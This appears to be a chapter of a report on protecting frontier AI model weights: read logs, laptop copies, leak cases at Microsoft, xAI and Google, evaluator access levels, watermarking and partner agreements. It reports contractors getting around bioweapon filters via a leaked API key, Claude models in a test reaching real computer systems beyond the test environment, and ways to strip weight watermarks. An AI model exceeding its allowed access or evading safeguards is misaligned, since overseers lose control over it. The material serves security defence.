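A read log is one of the less intrusive ways to monitor staff, because it covers work files on company systems and doesn't require reading messages or recording screens. Over months, it can still show who works at night, who is preparing to change teams, and which safety researcher examined a model shortly before someone complained to a regulator. The log would therefore be very useful to a manager trying to identify a whistleblower.

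The lab can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes in routine reviews. An analyst who needs a name would ask a second person to approve the lookup, and the system would log the lookup too. Google has a separate permission for viewing read logs, so people with the ordinary log-viewing role don't see them. The lab should also rule out using the log to judge productivity, because staff who suspect it is used this way will resist the whole system and perhaps look for ways to work outside it.

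Staff need to know that the log exists. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer that read an engineer's messages, the European Court of Human Rights listed advance notice among the factors that decide whether monitoring is lawful, along with the extent of the monitoring and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A log limited to weight files should fare well on the last two factors. Publishing the general rules weakens security only slightly, as long as the exact thresholds and the list of decoys stay secret.

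If stolen weights appear online a year after the theft, the default logs on AWS, Google and Azure would have no record of the read. AWS provides 90 days of free history, but only for management events. Google keeps read logs for 30 days unless the customer chooses longer. According to Microsoft's *Azure Monitor pricing*, Azure's standard plan includes 31 days of retention, or 90 with Microsoft's security product Sentinel, and customers can pay to extend this to 12 years.

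Storage costs too little to justify deleting logs early. At Google's rate of $0.01 per GiB a month, a year of entries from the example would cost less than $7 a month to keep. AWS's sample schedule deletes logs after seven years, but after six months it moves them to archives that staff must restore before searching. Logs of weight reads should stay searchable for at least the first year, since an investigation may begin with only the hash of a leaked file.

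Privacy is the stronger argument for limiting how long logs are kept. A lab could keep names for perhaps 18 months, and keep the file, job and byte count for as long as the model is worth stealing. Deleting names from the entries would break a hash chain, so the log should identify readers only by random codes from the start, with a separate list linking codes to people. The lab can then delete old lines from that list without changing the chain. After 18 months it could no longer identify the reader, which would matter if a theft surfaced very late. For its few most dangerous models, a lab might reasonably keep the names longer and tell the affected staff why.

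## Keeping weights off laptops, notebooks and development machines

When a researcher copies a checkpoint to a laptop, a read log can record the copying but not what happens to the file afterwards. Researchers take their laptops home, connect them to hotel networks and install whatever software they choose. A laptop may also back up automatically to a server that nobody expects to hold weights.

Thiergart said in a talk published on 30 May 2025 that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops. She expected them to reduce this until weights were stored only in data centres. She didn't name any labs or say how common the practice was, and it may have changed in the 18 months since. She also estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3. That would make the practice less surprising, because under RAND's security levels researchers can make extra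 copies on their own until SL3.

### Why researchers want local copies

Most of the reasons researchers copy weights to local machines are mundane. Debugging is quicker when they can stop a program at the fault and inspect every value, without waiting for a free machine on the cluster. They may want to redraw a chart twenty times for a talk. Some have a poor connection at home or are about to board a plane. Many also learned to work this way at university, where the models were public and copying them wasn't a concern.

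Whether a copy fits depends on the laptop. The table assumes one with a 1 TB disk and 64 GB of memory.

| Copy | Size | Fits on the disk? | Runs on the laptop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 1 GB | Yes | Only with a base model that also fits |
| Distilled model, 3 billion parameters at 4 bits | 1.5 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune, 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | 15 GB | Yes | Yes |
| One-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 500 GB | Yes | No |
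| The same model at 16 bits | 2 TB | No | No |
| Its full training checkpoint | 14 TB | No | No |

A laptop that can't run a model may still have room to store it, and a thief can run the stolen file elsewhere. The half-terabyte version is therefore the worst thing to find on a laptop, even though a researcher has little use for a model that won't run there. A gigabit office network can transfer it in little more than an hour, unless the lab's egress limit also covers traffic from the cluster to staff laptops.

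### Files, credentials and notebook servers

Full-disk encryption protects a weight file if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, and it barely affects everyday use. Like encrypted cloud storage, it doesn't protect against malware running under the owner's account.

A laptop with no weights on it can be just as dangerous as one with them if it holds a credential for the weight store. Programs need a key or token to fetch a model, and researchers often save one in a script or settings file to avoid entering it each time. That credential may give access to every model its owner can read, including training checkpoints far too large for the laptop. A thief can copy it and use it from another machine without the owner noticing.

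Notebook servers run code that people type into a web page. Jupyter, the most common one, by default accepts connections only from the same machine and asks for a token. Researchers sometimes loosen these settings because the server is on a cluster machine and their browser is on a laptop. If they open the server to every address and turn off the token, anyone who finds it can run commands with the researcher's permissions, which on a research cluster often include reading weights.

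A lab that only searches laptops for weight files would miss both the credentials and the notebook servers.

### Microsoft's shared link

Microsoft's 38 TB leak began when its AI researchers publicly shared some image-recognition models. Their page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, linked to the models in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which opens Azure storage to anyone who has it. Wiz, the security company that found the leak, explains in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token opened the entire storage account, not just the models.

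The account also held backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) said both people had left the company, and the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It didn't say whether the passwords still worked. Neither company mentioned secret weights among the files, but a full backup copies whatever is on the disk, so a checkpoint on either workstation could have leaked.

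The researchers published the link in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023 while searching the internet for misconfigured storage, and Microsoft revoked its token two days later. Microsoft's scanner had already detected the link, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive.

The token also let anyone with the link change files, so an attacker could have replaced the published models, which used the pickle format, with files that ran malicious code. Neither company reported that anyone did this.

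Microsoft recommends that SAS links last an hour or less, but a public download page has to work for years. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for public files, which would have been a better control than a short expiry. The same misconfigured link would then have exposed only files that Microsoft meant to publish, although preventing tampering would still have required a read-only token.

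Administrators had little chance of finding the token in Azure, because a user's browser creates this type of token and Azure keeps no list of them. Revoking one means replacing the storage account's key, which also breaks every other token signed with that key. Wiz suggests blocking staff from reading account keys, so that they can create only tokens that Azure ties to their own identity, which last at most seven days.

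### xAI's published key

In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally published a private key in code on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that the key let anyone query at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. These included an unreleased version of the Grok chatbot, a development model and a model that appeared to be fine-tuned on data from Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

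The report describes query access and gives no sign that the key could download weight files. Exposing query access is much less serious than losing the weights, but strangers could still have collected the models' answers to train an imitation. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who first publicised the leak, also thought the models might reveal details of internal work at Musk's companies.

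GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys, alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to report the problem through xAI's bug bounty programme, which handles flaws that outsiders find. The code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. xAI didn't respond to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment, so outsiders don't know whether anybody misused the key.

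A scan that blocks code containing a key before it leaves the employee's machine would probably have prevented the leak. If the key had expired after eight hours, the exposure would have ended within a working day even if everyone had ignored GitGuardian's email. Narrower access would also have helped, since one employee's key opened 60 models that seem to come from several unrelated projects. Under the project groups described earlier, a researcher's key would open only seven models.

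### Google's trade secrets

The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who uploaded files for about a year, involved trade secrets about chips and data-centre software, not model weights. It is still relevant because court records describe in unusual detail how he took confidential material out through a company laptop.

Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about Google's AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied text from internal files into Apple Notes on his Google-issued MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then raised the figure to more than 1,000 in February 2025.

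Google logged uploads from its laptops, but its software didn't flag these uploads. According to The Wire China, an online magazine that reported on the trial, a member of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting had removed details the software used to recognise confidential material, such as a document's author and original folder. The software was also tracking six million uploads and downloads a day.

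Google also compared the locations of employees' badge scans and network logins, and a mismatch was supposed to raise an alert. While Ding was in China, his intern scanned Ding's badge at the office in California. The Wire China reports that Google missed the discrepancy, even though the network address of Ding's laptop should have shown where he was.

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded another 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then went through his upload history and found the earlier files, the first of which he had uploaded 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing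 on a one-way ticket.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions.

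On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The judge also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing in October, when the US State Department sanctioned his business network. At the trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the stolen files to anyone.

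Blocking uploads from company laptops to personal accounts would have closed the route Ding used. He could still have photographed his screen, but that would have been slow for thousands of pages. A list of approved software would have done little to stop him, because he used Apple Notes, which comes with every Mac. Google could have caught him three weeks earlier if the investigator had checked his older uploads before closing the case.

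Weights are easier to protect than documents in one respect, since nobody can photograph half a terabyte of numbers. But software that recognises a weight file only by its name, folder or hash can fail as Google's did, because a thief can convert the file to another format before copying it out.

Outsiders exposed the full extent of all three leaks. Each time, somebody inside the company had already received a warning, but nobody followed it up properly. This pattern may partly reflect which cases become public, because companies seldom announce leaks they catch themselves.

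### Working without a local copy

Remote development is probably the most useful control. The laptop displays the editor, while the files and programs stay in the cluster with the weights. If a researcher wants to plot how a model's weights are distributed, for example, the cluster can count how many of the billions of values fall into each of 100 ranges and send back the 100 counts. She can then redraw the chart on her laptop using only those counts.

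Notebooks can work the same way if the server runs inside the cluster and people can reach it only through the lab's normal sign-in. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside its weight enclaves, so notebooks couldn't be used there.

Remote development needs a good connection. If a slow system wastes ten minutes a day for each of 200 researchers, the lab loses about 33 hours of work daily, roughly what four full-time researchers do. Frustrated researchers will also look for ways to make local copies, so paying for a faster system improves security too. The lab still needs controls on outgoing data, because remote development doesn't stop an insider from hiding weights in a program's results.

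For work on a plane, researchers can use a small stand-in model that has the same general structure as the real one but contains random numbers. Suppose the stand-in has four layers, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A common estimate for a language model is 12 × width² weights per layer:

Layers: 4 × 12 × 256² ≈ 3.1 million weights

Vocabulary table: 50,000 × 256 = 12.8 million weights

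The model takes up about 32 MB at two bytes per parameter. A thief would gain nothing from its weights, but the accompanying code might reveal a secret architecture.

A stand-in is enough to find most mistakes in how a program loads, reshapes or saves a model. It won't reproduce a fault that depends on the trained values or appears only at full scale, such as a number that grows too large for its 16-bit format. If the work needs a model that can write sensible text, a small public one will often do. The smallest K2 model takes up about 2 GB.

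### Protecting the laptops that remain

Even a laptop without weights needs protection, because its owner uses it to sign in to systems that hold them. Anthropic's listed controls for staff devices include binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only programs the company has approved. This blocks a lot of malicious software, including programs that search for stored keys.

Approved-software lists are a bigger nuisance for researchers than for most office staff, because researchers try new tools all the time. If approval takes a week, they will ask for exemptions. The lists also protect researchers less. Most AI researchers use Python, and once Python is approved, it can run almost any script, including a malicious one in a downloaded package. The lab therefore has to check packages too, perhaps by offering an internal library of versions it has already scanned.

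Hardware security keys are much less trouble. Carlucci and colleagues include them among the controls they assume for a typical frontier lab. The user taps the key to sign in, and it responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything reusable. But the laptop usually stores a session token after sign-in, and a thief who copies the token may not need the key until the session ends.

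Short-lived credentials limit that damage. If a one-hour token leaked by accident, the exposure would last an hour at most, whereas xAI's leak lasted at least 59 days. Long jobs need automatic renewal, and the K2 flagship's 13.3 days of post-training would have required about 320 hourly renewals. If the renewal service goes down for more than an hour, jobs that need to read storage will start failing, so the lab has to keep the service as reliable as the cluster. Expiry also does little against malware that stays on a laptop, because it can keep stealing new tokens while the owner is signed in.

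The lab should also scan for mistakes. Software can check code for keys before the code leaves a laptop. It can also look for weight files on laptops and in their backups, using the same format and size checks as the lab's other discovery scans. To protect privacy, this file scan can report only suspected weight files and ignore personal documents.

Scan findings should go to the security team as well as to the person who made the mistake, because a busy employee can easily miss an email. When a scan finds an exposed key, the lab should replace the key before investigating. If keys are short-lived and each opens only a few models, replacing one takes so little work that the lab can do it even for false alarms.

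### What the EU Code says about unmanaged devices

The EU Code of Practice partly addresses this problem in its measures for unreleased models. Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* summarises one of them as preventing unauthorised copying of model parameters to unmanaged devices, which are devices the company doesn't administer, such as a researcher's own laptop. The Code also calls for policies on removable media, which would cover USB sticks and portable disks.

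The measure doesn't ban weights from company laptops, because those are normally managed devices. A signatory that allows such copies still has to list the laptops in the registry the Code requires. At a lab with a few hundred researchers, keeping that list accurate could easily be more work than moving the weights back to the cluster.

Ding's case shows that managing devices isn't enough. He transferred files from a Google-owned laptop to a personal account. A narrow reading of the Code's measure might not cover such an account, because it isn't obviously a "device". A lab should treat any destination it doesn't control, such as a USB stick or a cloud account, as unmanaged, and should block transfers to it as well as raise an alert.

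### When a researcher asks for a copy

Researchers will put up with a refusal more readily if it comes quickly and includes an alternative. The lab could settle most requests by asking these questions in order:

1. **Is the copy at SL3 or above?** If so, refuse, however small the file is, and offer remote access or a stand-in.
2. **Is it at SL1, or already public?** If so, allow it on any company laptop. Copies of unreleased models still need a registry entry.
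3. **For an SL2 copy, would remote access, a stand-in or a public model do the job?** If so, use that instead.
4. **Can the laptop meet the lab's conditions?** The lab should manage the laptop, encrypt its disk and exclude the weight file from backups. The registry entry should name the laptop and a deletion date no more than 14 days away. If any of this is missing, refuse.

If the copy's level is unknown, the lab should treat it as SL3 until someone checks. A manager shouldn't be able to override a refusal because of a deadline. If several people make the same request because remote access is too slow, the lab should fix the remote system.

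Suppose a researcher wants to take a half-terabyte SL3 model on a long flight to fix a plotting program. The lab refuses, so she takes the 32 MB stand-in and the totals for her chart instead. A colleague at a field site with no reliable connection asks for a three-billion-parameter distilled model that a reviewer has lowered to SL2. He needs that particular model, so the lab lets him keep it for two weeks on a laptop that meets the conditions.

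Another researcher asks for a one-gigabyte adapter that removes refusals from a public model. Such an adapter stays at SL3 despite its small size, so she has to work with it on the cluster.

When the two-week copy reaches its deletion date, the lab's management software should delete it automatically. The registry should list the laptop as a storage location until a scan confirms the file is gone. If the laptop has been offline since the flight out, the lab can suspend its owner's access to other weights until the laptop reconnects.

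## Copies held by cloud providers, evaluators and other partners

Controls on laptops and clusters cover only the machines a lab runs. Labs also depend on partner environments, which are other organisations' systems that hold or run their models. Once weights are in a partner environment, their security depends on the partner's staff, buildings and software, most of which the lab can't inspect.

### Who gets files and who gets queries

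| Partner | What it gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Files | Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for customers |
| Government clouds | Files, on isolated networks | Claude Gov, a version for US national security work |
| Government laboratories | Files, if their network is isolated | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos |
| Outside evaluators | Usually queries | Groups that test models before release |
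| Academic collaborators | Queries, but sometimes files | Meta's LLaMA |
| Early customers | Queries, but sometimes files | A Mistral model in 2024 |
| Data-labelling contractors | Queries | Workers who rate a model's answers |

Cloud companies probably hold the most copies, and not only of production models. OpenAI's research clusters ran on Microsoft's cloud in 2024, so research checkpoints were stored in Microsoft's data centres. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also lists fine-tunes on Amazon's Bedrock service that Anthropic had not evaluated, some of them made by customers.

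Claude Gov runs in the Secret and Top Secret clouds that Amazon operates for the US government. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks, which is stricter than the rules for commercial customers. But Anthropic trained the model to refuse fewer national security requests and, as of February, did not monitor how people used it, so it had to trust the government to notice misuse.

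Partners can misuse a model even if they can only query it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential a program uses to query a model, and used it for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the model's weights, so closing the route the contractors had used ended their access.

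### Two leaks and a planned delivery

On 24 February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, and let researchers download the weights if it approved their applications. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on a public forum. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The largest model had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 GB.

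*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes this leak as accidental exposure, a category with no adversary, and attributes it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. That describes Meta's side fairly well, but whoever posted the link presumably did so on purpose, so it seems more useful to treat the case as a deliberate leak that Meta's method of sharing made very likely.

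Suppose each approved researcher has a 1 in 500 chance of passing the files to someone who will publish them. The chance of a leak is about 1% with five recipients, but with 1,000 it rises to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, even though nearly all of them are trustworthy. Checking applicants more carefully would help less than giving most of them query access instead of the files.

Mistral shared a model with far fewer people, and it still leaked. In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a compressed 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's private models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's public Llama 2 to start working with selected customers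 quickly.

The damage was probably modest, since Mistral was already moving on to better models. Still, compressed copies are risky because they are easy to run. At 4 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB and runs on a well-equipped home computer, so people could use the leaked file immediately. Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, but he didn't say whether it led Mistral to the customer.

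OpenAI planned its transfer of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Scientists from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. The laboratory said Venado would run on a classified network. Such a network can't send queries to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI had to send the weights to the laboratory.

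Los Alamos has armed guards, cleared staff and decades of experience with secrets, so it is likely to protect the files at least as well as OpenAI does. But OpenAI can't monitor the queries, cut off a user or push out an urgent fix over the internet. In its announcement, OpenAI described the purpose and the users and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on the work, but it didn't say who holds the keys or when the laboratory must delete its copy.

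### Whether data-centre staff count as insiders

Government laboratories are a small part of the problem, because most copies outside a lab's own buildings are in commercial data centres. In November 2025, when Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in hosting Claude, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. The argument had four steps:

1. The ASL-3 standard promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those at Anthropic's suppliers.
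2. Models under ASL-3 ran in a large number of ordinary Amazon and Google data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Skilled people with that access could probably read the weights from memory.
4. Anthropic was therefore not well protected against an attacker it had listed as in scope.

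The critic's complaint was that a published commitment should mean what it appears to mean. The critic didn't think Anthropic had been reckless or that the theft was likely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would find an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%.

Anthropic staff gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. One was that the scenario was out of scope because the May 2025 amendment had excluded sophisticated insiders, and a supplier's staff can be insiders. The US government's cybersecurity agency defines insiders broadly enough to support this reading. The critic replied that no one they had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. The critic estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that most readers would expect 50 to 100.

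The other answer was that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to every cloud environment. An employee who had first called the scenario out of scope later explained that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access weights. The policy defines the term more broadly, as anyone with access to systems that process weights, and he didn't know why it does. On his reading, a data-centre technician who wasn't authorised to access weights was in scope, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against that technician. He also said he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

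Another participant pointed out that Amazon's Nitro servers give Amazon staff no way to log in to a customer's machine, and that a security consultancy had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The critic also cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which lists what a data centre would need to resist physical attacks, and took this to suggest that most data centres don't yet have it.

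Nitro is good evidence of protection against a lone technician or a stolen administrator account. It is weaker evidence of protection against a theft ordered by the provider's leadership, because the same company designs the servers, writes their software and guards the building. The SL5 draft's finding that commercial accelerators lack promised protection against physical attack also supports the critic's view.

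Anthropic does not state in version 3.4 of the policy whether a supplier's staff are insiders, so readers can no longer settle the question from the text. The policy does make one official responsible for checking that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. Outsiders still don't know how many people at the cloud companies could reach the weights, or whether anyone independent has tested the protections at all three. A lab could avoid this kind of dispute by listing its suppliers' technicians, administrators and executives as separate groups and stating which groups its controls should stop.

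### How much access evaluators need

Evaluators raise a different problem, because the lab wants them to find things it may have missed about the model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The EU Code commits companies to giving independent evaluators appropriate access, but doesn't define what access is appropriate.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

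- **Black-box access** lets evaluators send prompts and read answers. It can include the model's written reasoning, earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions.
- **Grey-box access** adds some view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next token, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data.
- **White-box access** adds full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with any training objective.

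Evaluators usually get black-box access. Even this involves research copies, since they query checkpoints and helpful-only models that customers never see. The main weakness of black-box access is that nobody can try every prompt, so an evaluator who finds no dangerous behaviour may have asked the wrong questions. Fine-tuning a model or working with its internals can reveal abilities that prompting misses, and a thief with the weights could find those abilities too.

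Deeper access also reveals more about the design. To choose the next token, a model multiplies its last internal state, a list of *d* numbers, by a fixed grid of weights to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The number *d* is the model's width, and every list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* patterns. In a toy model with *d* = 2 and three tokens, if two prompts give the scores (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), a third might give (3, 2, 8), which is three times the first list plus twice the second. Every further list can also be built from the first two, so the evaluator learns that the model's width is two. For the K2 flagship, slightly more than 6,144 full lists of scores would reveal its width.

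That would leak a trade secret, but it would be much less serious than losing the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct parts of the weights, and they consider white-box access the riskiest level. They also argue that a lab can lower the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators work through an API, or by inviting them on site. Evaluators can therefore study a model's internals in depth without holding its files.

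Time limits on access matter as much as technical limits. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer period, though, the lab may keep training and release a different checkpoint from the one they tested. Giving evaluators the checkpoint's hash from the registry would at least let them identify which version their results describe.

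### The RUSI framework

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for a task force at RUSI, a British defence research institute, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts and held three workshops in late 2025. The result is a grid that rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. These are some of its ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Access that outlasts approval |
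|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous. This matches the threat to research copies, because a checkpoint altered by an evaluator could do lasting harm if the lab later built on it. The lab should discard every copy an outsider has changed, or at least never develop another model from one.

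The grid seems to understate two risks for a lab that hands over files. It has no rating for lasting access after someone has read a model's internals, yet anyone who has copied the weights still has them after the account closes. It also rates infrastructure as only a medium risk for theft, and its example is a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from clues such as timing or power use. A cloud company that can read a machine's memory could steal the weights more directly. The task force was thinking about evaluators rather than cloud companies, so a lab shouldn't apply this rating to its hosting contracts.

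The ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Few of the incidents they cite involved an evaluator. They also adapt the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues, adding the weights themselves to white-box access. A lab and an evaluator could therefore agree on "white-box access" but mean different things by it, so their contract should list what the evaluator will get.

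### Four ways to give access

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can learn | What the lab risks |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | How the model behaves, with or without refusals | Harmful answers, a stolen API key, an imitation trained on the outputs |
| On-site access | Behaviour and internals, on the lab's machines | Visitors seeing other secrets; theft by someone inside the building |
| Secured remote environment | Much the same, using the evaluator's own code | Weights hidden in the results; flaws in the environment |
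| Transferred copy | Everything about the weights, for as long as the evaluator keeps them | Permanent loss of the model |

For most routine tests, query access to a helpful-only version of the model is enough. When a release decision depends on the result, a secured remote environment is probably the best choice. In that environment, evaluators run their programs on lab-controlled machines that hold the weights, and take away only results that pass a check. On-site work offers similar depth but takes more staff time, because someone has to escort visitors and prepare rooms.

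Both arrangements leave the evaluator dependent on the lab. The lab might see the test questions and train a later model on them, or end access before the evaluator can repeat a surprising result. Secure enclaves, a form of confidential computing, could protect both the weights and the questions. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools need to become more efficient for large computations, and that some require everyone to be online at once.

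Giving an evaluator a copy of the model solves the evaluator's problems but creates a much larger security problem for the lab. It makes sense mainly for an organisation like Los Alamos, which must work on an isolated network and can guard the files well. University groups and small non-profits rarely have that need or that level of security.

A partner's systems still matter when a lab keeps the weights in-house. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cybersecurity safeguards for a test, gained access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its spring security drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

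Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. The evaluator's environment should by default connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside that environment. Evaluators must check this before every evaluation, set explicit limits in each prompt and monitor runs as they happen. These conditions apply to partners who run their own test systems on models with reduced safeguards. They would do little to constrain a partner that holds the weights, because it could run the model without Anthropic's API.

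### Marking each partner's copy

If a lab sends model files to partners, it can make each copy slightly different so that a leaked copy can be traced to the partner that received it. One simple method uses a secret list of weights and gives each partner its own code of plus and minus signs. The lab raises each listed weight for a plus and lowers it for a minus, by an amount too small to affect the model's answers.

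To check a leaked file, the lab subtracts its original weights, multiplies each difference by the partner's sign and adds up the results:

score = Σ signᵢ × (leaked weightᵢ − original weightᵢ)

For the right partner, the nudges all add up. If there are *n* marked weights and each nudge has size *e*, their total is *n* × *e*. Fine-tuning and compression also change the weights, but those changes have no reason to follow the secret signs, so they mostly cancel out. If a typical change has size *s*, the changes leave random noise of about √*n* × *s*. The mark therefore stands out from the noise by

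√n × e / s

Suppose the lab marks a copy by nudging a million weights, a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, and compression then changes each weight by 100 times the size of the nudge. The mark still scores √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 times the noise. Rounding during compression erases most of the nudges, but a few push a weight over a rounding boundary, and a million weights yield enough of these to detect the mark.

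A partner with a different code would score about zero, with some variation from noise. If the lab has 40 partners and accuses one only when its score exceeds five times the noise, the chance of wrongly accusing any of the 39 innocent partners is about 1 in 90,000.

A determined thief has several ways to attack the mark:

- **Adding noise** ten times larger than the compression error cuts the score from 10 to 1, which proves nothing. That much noise would probably ruin a 4-bit model. The lab can also restore the score by marking 100 million weights.
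- **Averaging copies** from two partners halves each partner's score to 5, which still points to both. With four copies, each score falls to 2.5, and the lab can no longer be sure.
- **Shuffling** the model's internal units moves the marked weights, so the lab has to match the units to its original before it checks the score.
- **Distillation** removes the mark completely.

Uchida and colleagues found in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that a watermark in an image classifier survived fine-tuning and remained intact after they removed 65% of the weights. That network was tiny by today's standards, and the test doesn't show whether the watermark would survive a deliberate attempt to erase it.

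Checking for a mark in the weights also requires the leaked file. If a thief offers the stolen model only through a website, the lab needs a mark that appears in the model's answers, such as an odd reply to a secret prompt. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), trained 24,576 such prompt-reply pairs into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without making it noticeably worse. The replies persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. Having thousands of pairs lets the lab give each partner a different set and replace the few that each check uses up by revealing them.

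These marks work much less well against someone trying to evade them. In another 2025 paper, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues defeated all ten of the recent schemes for recognising a model that they attacked, while keeping the models useful. For instance, a thief can filter out odd replies so that the lab never sees the evidence. Marks are therefore likely to identify a careless employee like the one in Mistral's case, but much less likely to identify a state that knows to look for them.

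Even a clear match identifies only which partner's copy leaked. The person responsible could be an employee of the partner, an intruder on its network, or someone at the lab who took the copy before delivery. The lab should limit who can see the codes and have the partner sign for the hash of the file it receives. Each marked copy also needs its own registry entry.

### What a transfer agreement needs

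Hurel and colleagues sort their recommended controls into technical, procedural and contractual ones. They make labs responsible for the technical controls and both sides jointly responsible for the contracts. Their list covers evaluators in general. For a partner that will hold files, an agreement should settle at least the following:

| Term | What it should specify |
|---|---|
| The copy | Its hash, protection level and delivery method, with the key sent separately |
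| Purpose | The permitted work, and a ban on training imitations from the outputs |
| Location | Named machines, and a ban on moving or backing up the files elsewhere |
| People | Who may open the files, how the partner vets them, and which actions need two people |
| Security | An assessment before delivery, against the level the lab itself applies to that model |
| New versions | Fine-tunes and compressed copies inherit every term |
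| Logs | A record of every read, which the lab can inspect |
| Incidents | Notice to the lab within a fixed number of hours, and help with the investigation |
| Dangerous findings | How quickly the partner tells the lab, and who else may know |
| Publication | The evaluator's right to publish its conclusions, with limits only on hazardous or secret details |
| Ending | An expiry date, deletion of every copy and backup, and written evidence of both |

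The clause on new versions is easy to forget, but without it a partner could honestly believe that its agreement covered only the original model and not a compressed copy, like the Mistral file that leaked. The publication clause protects the public more than the lab, because without it a lab could use secrecy terms to hide a bad result. Hurel and colleagues also recommend legal protection for good-faith research, so that an evaluator who reports a flaw doesn't risk a lawsuit.

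Financial penalties are a weak guarantee that partners will protect their copies. A small evaluator could never cover the loss of a frontier model. A large cloud company could, but the lab would first have to prove what happened inside data centres that the company controls. Expiring keys are more dependable. If the partner's hardware has to renew its decryption key from the lab every week and never reveals it, a forgotten copy becomes unreadable within a week.

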